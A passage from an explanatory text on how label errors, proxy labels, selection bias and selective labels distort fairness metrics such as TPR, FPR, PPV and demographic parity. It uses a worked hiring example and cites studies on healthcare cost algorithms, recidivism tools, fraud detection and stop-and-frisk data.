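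In the example, an audit of equal opportunity would correctly find no gap. An audit of equalized odds would find a false gap of 7.5 points in FPR, and the measured gap in PPV would grow from 16.8 to 37.9 points. Both changes would make the screen look too generous to Group 2. A calibration check would too, since only 53% of Group 2's applicants with a score of 0.8 would have a positive label. An employer who believed these figures might raise the cutoff for Group 2, which the assessors had already treated unfairly.

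Label errors can also favour a group. Suppose the assessors record 100 of Group 1's 500 unqualified applicants as qualified, again at random. FPR stays at 20%, but TPR falls from 80% to 70% because the screen correctly rejected most of the mislabelled applicants. If the assessors make both kinds of error, measured TPR is 70% in Group 1 and 80% in Group 2, and an audit of equal opportunity would find discrimination against the group that the assessors favoured.

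*Label Bias, Label Shift* (Brown and Dai, 2020) includes both kinds of error in one model of label bias. In the paper's experiments, one fairness method produced models that were fair by the true labels but looked unfair when the test labels contained both kinds of error. Most of the methods tested were less sensitive.

Label errors can create a false gap even when every group has the same error rate. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong label for one applicant in ten, regardless of group or qualification. Measured TPR would be 74% in Group 1 and 67.6% in Group 2. Group 2 has more unqualified applicants, so those wrongly recorded as qualified make up a larger share of everyone recorded as qualified (70 of 340, compared with 50 of 500 in Group 1).

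Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, tested this kind of error by holding models fixed and flipping up to 30% of the test labels at random. They tracked calibration error, the gap between scores and the observed frequency of the outcome. On every dataset, calibration error changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest. In one income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed it by at least 20%.

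They attribute the difference to group size, but that can't be the whole explanation, because random flipping affects the same share of labels in a small group as in a large one. Different base rates could contribute, as in the clerk example, and so could different starting error rates, since the same absolute change is a larger percentage of a small error rate.

### Errors that depend on the decision

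Researchers often assume that errors are random in the sense used above. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) define label bias so that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true outcome, and they acknowledge that this is a simplification. Real errors may well be related to the screen's decisions. If the assessors underrate applicants without a degree, and the screen also gives those applicants low scores, most of the errors will be among people the screen rejected. If prejudiced managers label the people who come to an interview and a neutral test labels everyone else, all the errors will be among people the screen accepted.

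The number of errors is 100 in each of the last three rows below, and the screen's decisions are the same throughout.

| Group 2's mislabelled applicants | Measured TPR | Measured FPR | Measured PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 63.2% |
| 80 accepted, 20 rejected (random) | 80% | 27.5% | 42.1% |
| 40 accepted, 60 rejected | 100% | 22.5% | 52.6% |
| 100 accepted | 70% | 30% | 36.8% |

The two groups have the same true TPR, but label errors can make their measured TPRs differ. When the errors fall first on rejected applicants, all 60 qualified people whom the screen wrongly rejected are labeled unqualified. Group 2's measured TPR is then 100%, which is 20 points higher than Group 1's. When the errors fall only on accepted applicants, Group 2's measured TPR is 10 points lower than Group 1's.

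Even an auditor who knew that the assessors had mislabelled exactly a third of Group 2's qualified applicants would not know the true TPR. If a is the number of mislabelled applicants whom the screen accepted, measured TPR is (240 − a)/200, measured FPR is (140 + a)/800 and measured PPV is (240 − a)/380. The error rate determines the new TPR and FPR denominators, 200 and 800, but not a. To find a, the auditor would need to know which of the people recorded as unqualified are really qualified.

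Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, split the hidden positives in the same way and use the extreme cases to bound the true metrics. They study tools that predict reoffending, where the hidden positives are people who reoffend without being arrested. Measured TPR is too high whenever a tool flags these people less often than it flags reoffenders with a recorded arrest. Fogliato and colleagues think a tool is unlikely in practice to flag them more often, so the usual audit probably understates how many reoffenders the tool misses.

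### A model that reproduces the biased labels

Suppose the employer replaces the screen with a model that accepts exactly the applicants the assessors recorded as qualified. It accepts all 500 qualified applicants from Group 1, 200 of the 300 from Group 2, and nobody else.

| | Group 1 | Group 2, recorded labels | Group 2, true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| TPR | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
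| FPR | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPV | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Negative predictive value | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |

Judged by the recorded labels, this model appears to be a perfect predictor, so it satisfies equalized odds, predictive parity and sufficiency and seems exempt from the impossibility theorems. Yet it rejects a third of Group 2's qualified applicants and none of Group 1's. This is the most dangerous case for an auditor because the model fully reproduces the assessors' prejudice, and no metric that relies on their labels can detect it.

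Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, derive a formula for the hidden gap. If a model satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels, then:

true TPR gap = |measured TPR − measured FPR| × |v₁ − v₂|

where v₁ and v₂ are the shares of actual positives in each group with a negative label. For the model above, this gives 1 × 1/3, or 33.3 points. A less exact copy, with a measured TPR of 90% and a measured FPR of 10% in both groups, would have a hidden gap of 0.8 × 1/3, or 26.7 points. The better a model predicts the biased labels, the larger the gap that a clean audit result can conceal.

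However, the formula makes the strong assumption that, among people with the same recorded label, the model accepts those who are truly positive no more often than those who are truly negative. Wang and colleagues justify this by noting that the model learns only from recorded labels. But a model also uses features, such as an applicant's test results, which may track the true outcome better than the label does.

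For the original screen with random errors, the equation behind their formula would put Group 2's true TPR at 62.5%, but it is 80%. The formula is best read as describing models that nearly copy the labels.

The same problem occurs outside yes-or-no decisions. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a "biased ruler effect" in image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object. When the researchers increased the label corruption in a set of face images, the measured gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

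Demographic parity doesn't use labels, so it does show a gap in the hiring example. The copying model's acceptance rates differ by 30 points, and their ratio is 0.40, half the four-fifths threshold. A perfectly accurate model would have a gap of 20 points, so the assessors' errors account for the other 10. But an auditor can't calculate this without knowing Group 2's true base rate. If only 200 of the group's applicants had been qualified, the model would have made no mistakes, and its acceptance rates and every recorded count would have been the same. An auditor therefore needs outside evidence to establish whether the gap comes from biased labels or a real difference.

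Closing the gap in acceptance rates also doesn't necessarily undo the bias, since the employer might accept the wrong extra people. Enforcing demographic parity removed every disparity in Baumann's simulated lending data, but only because the simulation shifted the recorded outcome by the same amount for everyone in the disadvantaged group.

### Health costs as a label for health needs

An accurately recorded label can have the same effects as the hiring assessors' mistakes if it is a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites work by Jacobs and Wallach that traces many fairness failures to mismatches between a concept such as "risk" or "merit" and the data used to measure it.

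The best-documented case is the healthcare algorithm that used costs as its label. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the algorithm's scores to choose patients for a programme of extra care for people with complex needs. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration.

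The algorithm was close to fair when judged by its own label, cost. It was well calibrated, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, for example $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. An auditor with only cost data would probably have passed it.

Obermeyer and colleagues also had medical records, which gave a different result. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care, so a model that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate their needs.

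In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the programme's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically selected for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A count of diagnosed conditions is also a recorded label, and patients who see doctors less often may have fewer diagnoses. If this is true of Black patients, the count understates their needs, and the true gap is larger. Laboratory results and vital signs are less affected by this problem, and they also showed a gap. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

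The researchers then trained new models that differed only in their label. Among the patients each model placed in the top 3%, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The three models performed fairly similarly on one another's outcomes, so there was little sign in their overall accuracy that the choice of label would nearly double the Black share.

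*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a similar contrast using a measure based on how easily a model learns about each subgroup. Black and white high-risk patients differed significantly on this measure when high risk was defined by predicted costs, but not when it was defined by predicted chronic conditions.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, with the same features and training process.

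### Arrests as a label for offences

Hospitals can check costs against medical records, but courts have no comparable record of who reoffends. Tools such as COMPAS are therefore trained and tested on arrests, which depend on police activity as well as on what people do.

The size of the resulting bias probably varies with the offence. Fogliato and colleagues cite limited evidence that unequal enforcement is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. The evidence of bias is much stronger for drug offences. Surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. So an audit based on arrests for violence is easier to defend than one based on all arrests, most of which are for lower-level offences.

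The formulas for random errors suggest that the gaps in COMPAS's error rates would remain even if the two groups really reoffended at the same rate. Suppose that white defendants' true reoffending rate was 51%, the rate recorded for Black defendants, that the records missed a random sample of white reoffenders, and that the records for Black defendants were correct. White defendants' FNR would still be 48%, compared with 28% for Black defendants. Their FPR would be about 16%, down from the recorded 23%, so the gap with Black defendants' 45% would widen.

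PPV would be about 77% for white defendants, compared with 62% for Black defendants, so the predictive parity that Northpointe cited in the tool's defence would disappear too. Equal base rates allow a tool to satisfy all these criteria together but don't guarantee that it will. Fogliato and colleagues considered the same scenario without assuming random errors, and they found larger disparities than the recorded ones for most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders.

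### When extra features make predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that when the label is biased, adding a feature to a model may improve its predictions of the recorded label but worsen its predictions of the true outcome. This can happen when developers give a model every feature they have, as they commonly do, on the theory that extra information will either help or do no harm.

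Their main example concerns two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little influence on criminal behaviour, the person in that neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because heavier policing leads to more arrests per offence. That person is therefore less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will learn to raise their risk score, whereas a model of offending should lower it.

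Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general result about squared error. Compare a simple model with one that has an extra feature, both of which predict the recorded label as well as their features allow. Adding the feature changes the average squared error on the true outcome by:

V − 2C

V is the average variance of the larger model's predictions among people whom the simple model cannot tell apart. C is the average covariance, among those same people, between the larger model's predictions and the true outcome. If C is zero or negative, any extra feature that changes the predictions increases the error. So if the larger model's predictions are linear in the feature, developers should exclude it when its correlations with the recorded label and with the true outcome have opposite signs, after accounting for the other features.

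The formula also implies that a feature can do harm when both correlations have the same sign. Suppose half of the people with a given arrest record live in heavily policed areas, and 50% of that half are rearrested, compared with 30% of the other half. The simple model predicts 40% for everybody, while the larger model, which includes neighbourhood, predicts 50% for people in heavily policed areas and 30% for the rest. V is then 0.01, and adding neighbourhood reduces the error only if the true reoffending rate is more than 10 points higher in heavily policed areas, which is half the difference in rearrest rates.

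If the recorded label differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, the usual advice to use more features holds. With label bias, a developer who tests on recorded labels will see an improvement whether or not the added features improve predictions of the true outcome.

The health data allow a practical test because they contain both costs and a measure of need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs, one with 150 features and one with 128, which left out demographics and past spending. At every programme size they examined, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

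In a criminal justice study, researchers had to simulate the true outcome, so they took 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county and generated future offences under different assumptions about how neighbourhood relates to offending. Leaving neighbourhood out of the model gave better predictions when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record. Including it gave better predictions when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data cannot show which assumption is right, so a developer would need other evidence about offending, such as surveys, to decide whether to include neighbourhood.

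## How unrepresentative sampling changes each metric

Even if every label is correct, a dataset can mislead an auditor if it contains too few members of a group or leaves out certain kinds of people. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews et al., 2024) reports selection bias in 85% of 14 datasets that researchers use to test fairness methods.

To separate this problem from label errors, suppose the assessors now record every applicant correctly and the hiring screen makes the same decisions as before. The only change is which of Group 2's 1,000 applicants appear in the evaluation data. Group 1's data remain complete.

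### Too few people from one group

If the auditor receives a random 10% of Group 2's records, the sample contains, on average, 24 true positives, 6 false negatives, 14 false positives and 56 true negatives. These are the original proportions, so the expected value of every rate stays the same.

The rates become much less precise. The standard error of a rate, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is roughly √(rate × (1 − rate) / n), where n is the number of people in the rate's denominator. TPR now depends on about 30 qualified applicants, so its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 7.3 percentage points. PPV depends on 38 accepted applicants and has a standard error of 7.8 points. The acceptance rate uses all 100 people and has a standard error of 4.9 points.

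Chance alone can therefore produce a gap. An auditor who reports only the size of the TPR gap, not its direction, would find about 6 points on average, although the true gap is zero. Chance can also hide a gap. In more than a third of such samples, Group 2's acceptance rate would be at least 40%, and the screen would meet the four-fifths threshold that it fails on the full data.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measures how often a statistical test misses a real gap. The researchers generated artificial data in which the true TPR was 85% for a large reference group and 70% for small groups. The test detected the gap in 11% of the groups with about 6 positives, 45% of those with about 34, and 98% of those with about 204. So an auditor with 30 qualified applicants from a small group would probably miss a 15-point gap. The paper recommends treating such a group as unresolved and looking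 at other evidence, such as the features the system uses.

In very small groups, the standard error is itself unreliable. If the sample contains only five qualified applicants and the true TPR is 80%, the screen has about a one-in-three chance of accepting all five. The measured TPR is then 100%, and the formula gives a standard error of zero. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, also gives zero because every resample contains only accepted applicants. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns against using bootstrap intervals for extremely small samples.

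Some metrics deteriorate faster than others. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) generated all 553 million ways of distributing 56 people among the eight cells of two confusion matrices. With only one positive in each group, the true positive rate (TPR) can only be 0% or 100%, so the gap between groups is either zero or 100 percentage points. TPR is undefined if a group has no positives, whereas demographic parity is undefined only if a group is missing altogether.

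This exercise gives equal weight to plausible and absurd matrices, but an experiment with real models gave similar results. Brzezinski and colleagues drew samples of 1,100 people from US census data, varied the share with high incomes, and trained six kinds of model to predict income. The demographic parity gap between women and men was among the most stable metrics. The TPR gap became unstable when few people had high incomes, and the PPV gap was even less stable, since its denominator also depends on how many people the model accepts. Some of this instability probably came from the models, because the researchers retrained them on each sample.

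### When inclusion depends on the outcome

Now suppose half of Group 2's unqualified applicants withdraw before the assessors examine them, for reasons unrelated to the screen's decisions. The group's data then contain all 300 qualified applicants and 350 unqualified ones, and the screen accepted 70 of those 350.

TPR is still 240/300 and FPR is still 70/350, so an audit of equalized odds correctly finds no gap. The acceptance rate rises from 38% to 47.7%, which shrinks the gap with Group 1 from 12 points to 2.3. PPV rises from 63.2% to 77.4%, which shrinks that gap from 16.8 points to 2.6. The metrics disagreed on the full data but now nearly agree, because the withdrawals have raised Group 2's apparent base rate to 46.2%. If 400 unqualified applicants had withdrawn, the apparent base rate would be 50% and every gap would be zero.

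Leaving out half of the qualified applicants has the opposite effect. Group 2's acceptance rate falls to 30.6% and its PPV to 46.2%, so the screen seems to reject too many of the group's applicants when judged by acceptance rate and to accept too many when judged by PPV.

Favier and colleagues give a formula that covers both cases. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Within a group:

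odds in the data = δ × odds in the full population

where δ is the share of the group's positives who enter the data, divided by the share of its negatives who do. The formula applies to the whole group and to people with any particular combination of features. It assumes that, among people with the same group and outcome, inclusion does not depend on features.

In the first example, all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones enter the data, so δ is 2. The odds that an accepted applicant is qualified double from 240/140 to 240/70, which gives the PPV of 77.4%. The sampling also distorts measured calibration. In the data, 75% of applicants with a score of 0.6 are qualified, so a correct score looks too low.

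De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues point out in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?* (2025) that collecting more data in the same way does not reduce errors from selection bias. With a million applicants and the same pattern of withdrawals, the auditor would still measure a PPV of about 77.4%, with a much narrower confidence interval around that wrong value.

### Why a fair model can fail demographic parity on a selected sample

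Selection bias creates a problem for developers who use demographic parity as a target. Favier and colleagues consider a population in which two groups have the same base rate, and a model that gives each person their true probability of a positive outcome. The groups' average scores are equal in the full population. But if the data overrepresent positives in only one group, the average scores differ in the data, and the gap remains however large the dataset is.

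Before anyone withdraws, Group 2 has an average score of 30%, as does an identical group whose data stay complete. When half of Group 2's unqualified applicants withdraw, people with high scores make up more of the group, and its average rises to 35.3%. There is now a gap of 5.3 points between the two groups, although the model has not changed.

The proof uses Jensen's inequality. When the data overrepresent positives, the odds formula converts each person's probability in the biased data to a lower true probability, and the graph of this conversion curves upwards. For such a curve, converting each probability and then averaging gives a result at least as high as averaging first and then converting. In the example, averaging first gives the apparent base rate of 46.2%, which converts to the true base rate of 30%. Converting first gives the average score of 35.3%. The two results are equal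 only if the features carry no information about the outcome within the group.

A developer who forces the gap to zero on these data would therefore make the model less fair in the full population. Label errors do not cause this problem, because they leave acceptance rates unchanged. The remedy for selection bias is to measure acceptance rates on a representative set of applicants, even an unlabelled one. The theorem covers selection that favours positives in only one group. If selection favours them in both groups, the two distortions may partly cancel.

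### When inclusion depends on features or on the decision

Whether someone is left out of the sample can also depend on their features. Suppose 400 of Group 2's applicants have a degree and 600 do not. Of the 400 with a degree, 200 are qualified, and the screen accepts 180 of them, along with 80 of the 200 who are unqualified. Of the 600 without a degree, 100 are qualified, and the screen accepts 60 of them, along with 60 of the 500 who are unqualified.

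If the data leave out a random half of the applicants without a degree, every metric changes. Group 2's TPR rises from 80% to 84%, because the screen passes a larger share of qualified applicants with degrees than of those without. Leaving out half of the degree holders instead would lower the TPR to 75%. An auditor who doesn't know which people are missing can't tell whether the measured TPR is too high or too low.

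Omissions may depend on the decision, for instance if the employer deletes half of the rejected applicants' files. PPV and the negative predictive value then stay the same, while the acceptance rate, TPR and FPR rise. The table shows what an auditor would measure for Group 2 in each case, with the label errors from the earlier example for comparison.

| Fault in Group 2's data | Acceptance rate | TPR | FPR | PPV | Negative predictive value |
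|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 80% | 20% | 63.2% | 90.3% |
| Random 90% missing (on average) | 38% | 80% | 20% | 63.2% | 90.3% |
| A third of the qualified mislabelled at random | 38% | 80% | 27.5% | 42.1% | 93.5% |
| Half of the unqualified missing | 47.7% | 80% | 20% | 77.4% | 82.4% |
| Half of the qualified missing | 30.6% | 80% | 20% | 46.2% | 94.9% |
| Half of those without a degree missing | 45.7% | 84% | 24.4% | 65.6% | 89.5% |
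| Half of the rejected missing | 55.1% | 88.9% | 33.3% | 63.2% | 90.3% |

The acceptance rate provides a simple check on the sample. The employer's system should have a log of how many people it accepted from each group, including those nobody later assessed. If Group 2's acceptance rate is 38% in the log and 47.7% in the evaluation data, label errors cannot explain the difference. Matching rates do not prove that the sample is representative, however, because two kinds of omission can offset each other.

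The two simplest patterns are called label shift and covariate shift. Under label shift, people with the same outcome have the same mix of features in the data as in the population, as when some unqualified applicants withdraw at random. Under covariate shift, people with the same features have the same chance of a positive outcome in the data as in the population, as when some applicants without a degree are missing at random. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues argue that neither pattern describes most real data, in which both relationships can change at once. Methods that correct a metric for selection must assume a pattern of this kind, and the correction can fail if that assumption is wrong.

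### Selective labels

With selective labels, the rejected applicants' outcomes are missing altogether, so the auditor has only this much of the confusion matrices:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, qualified | 400 (TP) | Unknown |
| Group 1, unqualified | 100 (FP) | Unknown |
| Group 1, total | 500 | 500 |
| Group 2, qualified | 240 (TP) | Unknown |
| Group 2, unqualified | 140 (FP) | Unknown |
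| Group 2, total | 380 | 620 |

The auditor can still calculate acceptance rates and PPVs, so demographic parity and predictive parity remain measurable. TPR, FPR and the negative predictive value all depend on at least one of the missing cells. Between none and all of Group 2's 620 rejected applicants could be qualified, so its TPR could be anywhere from 27.9% to 100%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* describes accuracy and fairness in this situation as "partially identified", meaning the data limit them to a range but don't determine an exact value.

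Calculating equal opportunity from accepted applicants alone is misleading. Everyone in the calculation has been accepted, so TPR is 100% in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the measured gap is then always zero. A screen that accepted only 30 of Group 2's 300 qualified applicants would pass this audit, just as the present one does. Treating every rejected applicant as unqualified also gives a TPR of 100%, because it assumes there are no false negatives.

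An auditor could instead use a second model to predict the missing outcomes, but its errors would affect the metric. Suppose it overestimates the share of qualified people among rejected applicants by 5 percentage points in both groups. The auditor would then count 25 too many qualified applicants in Group 1 and 31 too many in Group 2. Measured TPR would fall to 76.2% in Group 1 and 72.5% in Group 2, a false gap of 3.7 points. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion grows with both the prediction error and the group's rejection rate, so a model with the same error in both groups can still create a gap.

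### Residual unfairness after a correction

Often the missing outcomes result from earlier human decisions, and the auditor wants to evaluate a new model that will replace the human decision-makers. The new model would reject some of the people whose outcomes are known, so the measured TPR is no longer automatically 100%, but it can still be wrong.

Suppose managers used to hire everyone from Group 1 but only degree holders from Group 2. The employer then knows the outcomes of 1,000 people from Group 1 and 400 from Group 2. Among these people, the screen's TPR is 80% for Group 1 and 90% for Group 2, so the screen appears to favour Group 2. If the employer raises Group 2's cut-off until its measured TPR is also 80%, the screen will reject another 20 qualified degree holders. Group 2's true TPR, which was equal to Group 1's before the change, will fall to 73.3% or lower.

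Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call this remaining gap "residual unfairness" and trace it to unequal benefit of the doubt. If a bank has approved loans generously for one group but only in the safest cases for the other, the second group's borrowers will have unusually high scores. A cut-off that gives both groups the same TPR among past borrowers will then be too strict for the full pool of applicants from the second group, which the bank had already treated more harshly.

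Kallus and Zhou tested this with records from Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York police programme under which officers stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict whether people suspected of having a weapon were carrying one, and adjusted it to target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the records. They then reweighted the records to match the city's population by race and police precinct. The estimated share of innocent people targeted was still 11% for white people, but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people, 16% for others and 20% for white Hispanic people.

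These estimates are rough because they assume that, within a race and precinct, the people officers stopped resemble the general population in every other recorded feature. Those features include the officers' reasons for suspicion, so the assumption is hard to believe. Still, the experiment shows that a correction can satisfy equal opportunity exactly in the available data but fail it under a plausible change of population.

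Prejudice in earlier decisions can lead a model to favour the group that those decisions harmed. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, study decision makers who use information that never enters the records. Suppose that prejudiced managers hire people from Group 2 only if they make an exceptional impression at interview, and that these impressions predict performance. Group 2's employees will then perform better than Group 1's employees with the same recorded features. A model trained on the employees' performance will overrate Group 2's applicants, and the more prejudiced the managers were, the more it will favour those applicants. A calibration audit of the employees would be biased in the same direction, because scores that were correct for Group 2's applicants would look too low.

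Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". It requires the developer to train the model only on people whose outcomes are known, and to measure those outcomes without prejudice. If the developer trains the model to predict the managers' decisions, or counts everyone they turned away as a failure, the model inherits the prejudice. So an auditor who knows that past decisions were prejudiced still needs to know what information the decision makers used and how the developer handled the missing outcomes.

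### When a system's own decisions become labels

Some organisations fill the missing cells with the system's own decisions. A bank that blocks an application as fraudulent never finds out whether it was. According to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022), banks commonly treat these applications as confirmed fraud when training the next model. If the applicant was honest, the bank has recorded a false positive as a true positive. The measured FPR therefore excludes the mistake, and the next model learns to repeat it.

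Pombal and colleagues simulated this process with more than 500,000 online applications to open a bank account, about 1% of which were fraudulent. They trained a series of models over several months, adding the applications each model rejected to the data with the label "fraud", and set the cut-off to give an FPR of 5% on the recorded labels. Measured against the real labels, the FPR for older applicants rose from about 8% in the first round to 30% in the last, and the gap between older and younger applicants widened. The overall FPR on the bank's own validation data would still have been 5%.

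The researchers also tried a standard fairness correction, setting a separate cut-off for each age group so that the groups had equal FPRs on the recorded labels. The real FPRs still tended to diverge as false labels accumulated. Dropping the oldest data brought the measured FPR closer to the real one, but seemed to widen the gap between the age groups. The experiment covers one bank and four rounds, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. The mechanism could operate wherever an organisation treats its own rejections as proof that they were correct.

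### Who belongs in the reference population

Every example of missing people assumes a complete population to compare the data with. Fawkes and colleagues call this the reference population and argue that it should at least be the population the organisation will use the model on. The same model can pass or fail depending on that use. Kallus and Zhou assumed that police would use their model to decide whom to stop, so the relevant population was the whole city. Other researchers had proposed a similar model as a second check on people officers already suspected. For that use, the right population would be the people in the stop records, and the adjusted model's equal rates of 11% would be accurate.

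An employer's reputation affects who applies for its jobs, and applicants are the obvious reference population in hiring. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a firm that women "know not to apply to". The firm may satisfy every metric in how it treats the few women who apply, even though its past discrimination has kept other women away.

Suppose another 300 qualified people from Group 2 would have applied if the employer had a better reputation. The screen's TPR for actual applicants is 80% in both groups. But of the 600 qualified people in Group 2 who applied or would have, only 240 (40%) get an interview. The EEOC's provision on employers that discourage one group from applying addresses the same problem.

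A wider reference population has drawbacks. The location or the pay may keep people from applying, and a gap that includes these people partly measures causes that the employer does not control. Employers also rarely have data on people who never applied, so the 300 in the example would be an estimate. An auditor deciding whether to replace the screen needs the 80% TPR, which describes the screen alone. A regulator investigating the employer has good reason to ask for the 40% TPR, because it describes the employer's hiring as a whole.

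## Whether the metrics detect bias that researchers added on purpose

In the hiring example, we know the true outcomes and the faults in the data, so we can calculate each metric's error. We rarely know both for real datasets. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran more than 45,000 experiments on common fairness datasets, testing each model on a held-out part of the same data. On the German credit data, the gap in equalized odds between men and women averaged 14.5 percentage points over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.6. Nobody knows what the gap would be with correct labels and a representative sample, so the experiments can't show whether the metric is accurate.

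Researchers can take a dataset, treat it as correct, add a known bias and check whether the metrics detect it. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) presents software for this procedure that lets users inject several biases at once and compare a model's results on biased training data and unaltered test data.

Hinnefeld and colleagues used this approach to test whether a metric's value changes when the data become biased. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2025) examines whether the value is still accurate, meaning close to the same metric's value on clean data.

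### Six metrics on four versions of one dataset

Hinnefeld and colleagues started with records on 129,993 US citizens. Each person had a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they were to sign up for a state agency's services, and the researchers treated this score as the truth. With a cut-off of 0.5, about 12% of the 10,653 Black people and 54% of the 119,340 white people counted as positive.

To add label bias, the researchers lowered the cut-off to 0.3 for white people and raised it to 0.7 for Black people, so a score of 0.5 gave a white person a positive label and a Black person a negative one. To add selection bias, they kept 80% of white people with scores of at least 0.5, 20% of white people with lower scores, and every Black person. This raised the share of positives among white people in the data from 54% to 82%. For data without selection bias, they kept a random half of everyone.

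These choices give four datasets: one with neither bias, one with label bias, one with selection bias and one with both. For each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression model on the training portion and calculated six metrics on the test portion.

| Metric | What it measures | Uses recorded labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Gap in average prediction | No |
| Difference in residuals | Gap in average prediction minus recorded label | Yes |
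| Equal opportunity | Gap in TPR | Yes |
| Equal mis-opportunity | Gap in FPR | Yes |
| Disparate impact | Ratio of acceptance rates | No |
| Normalized mutual information | How much the decision reveals about a person's race, from 0 (nothing) to 1 | No |

They ran the procedure twice. Experiment A used only the white people and randomly assigned them new race labels, so the two groups were the same size and both had base rates of about 54%. Experiment B used the original data, with base rates of 12% and 54%.

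In Experiment A, all six metrics showed the least bias on the unbiased dataset. All except the difference in residuals showed the most bias on the dataset with both label bias and selection bias. Most metrics were about equally sensitive to the two types of bias.

In Experiment B, all six metrics indicated substantial bias in the unbiased dataset, and most barely changed when the researchers added label bias. All except the difference in residuals still ranked the unbiased dataset as the least biased of the four. But this ranking is little help to an auditor, who normally has one dataset and no unbiased copy to compare it with.

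Hinnefeld and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics can distinguish bias from a real difference in base rates. Measures built to find faults in data may do better. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also injected known biases and found that each of its detection measures responded mainly to the type of bias it was designed to detect.

### Why unequal base rates obscured the label bias

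As in Experiment B, the acceptance-rate gap in the hiring example starts higher and grows less under label bias when the groups' base rates differ. A model that copies the labels has a gap of 20 points even when the labels are correct, and 30 points when the assessors mislabel a third of Group 2's qualified applicants. If half of Group 2 had been qualified, the same error rate would have raised the gap from zero to 16.7 points.

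This problem is more extreme in Hinnefeld and colleagues' data. In Experiment B, a model that reproduced the unbiased labels would have a 42-point gap in acceptance rates and a ratio of 0.22, far below the four-fifths threshold. Raising the cut-off for Black people there can lower their share of positives by at most 12 points, because only 12% were positive to begin with, whereas in Experiment A it can lower their share by up to 54 points. Lowering the cut-off for white people has the same effect on their labels in both experiments.

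Selection bias has no such ceiling here, since it raises the white base rate by 28 percentage points in both experiments. If a model reproduced the labels in Experiment B, selection bias would lower the ratio of acceptance rates from 0.22 to 0.15 and raise normalized mutual information from about 0.07 to 0.28. This fits the finding that most metrics changed more under selection bias than under label bias in that experiment.

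Another weakness of the metrics that use labels is that their gaps shrink as a model gets better at copying biased labels. The difference in residuals has this weakness, which may be why it was the only metric to misrank a dataset in each experiment.

In the earlier arithmetic, the screen was fixed, so label errors left acceptance rates unchanged. Hinnefeld and colleagues instead trained a new model on each dataset, so label bias in Experiment A could alter the model's decisions, which could change even metrics that don't use labels. In this design, a change in a metric combines the model's new behaviour with any error in measuring it.

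### How far to trust the experiments

Hinnefeld and colleagues acknowledge that the score they treated as the truth was the output of an earlier model. If that model underrated Black people, the "unbiased" dataset in Experiment B was biased, and the metrics correctly indicated bias. Experiment A is less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers assigned race at random, so errors in the score could not systematically favour either group.

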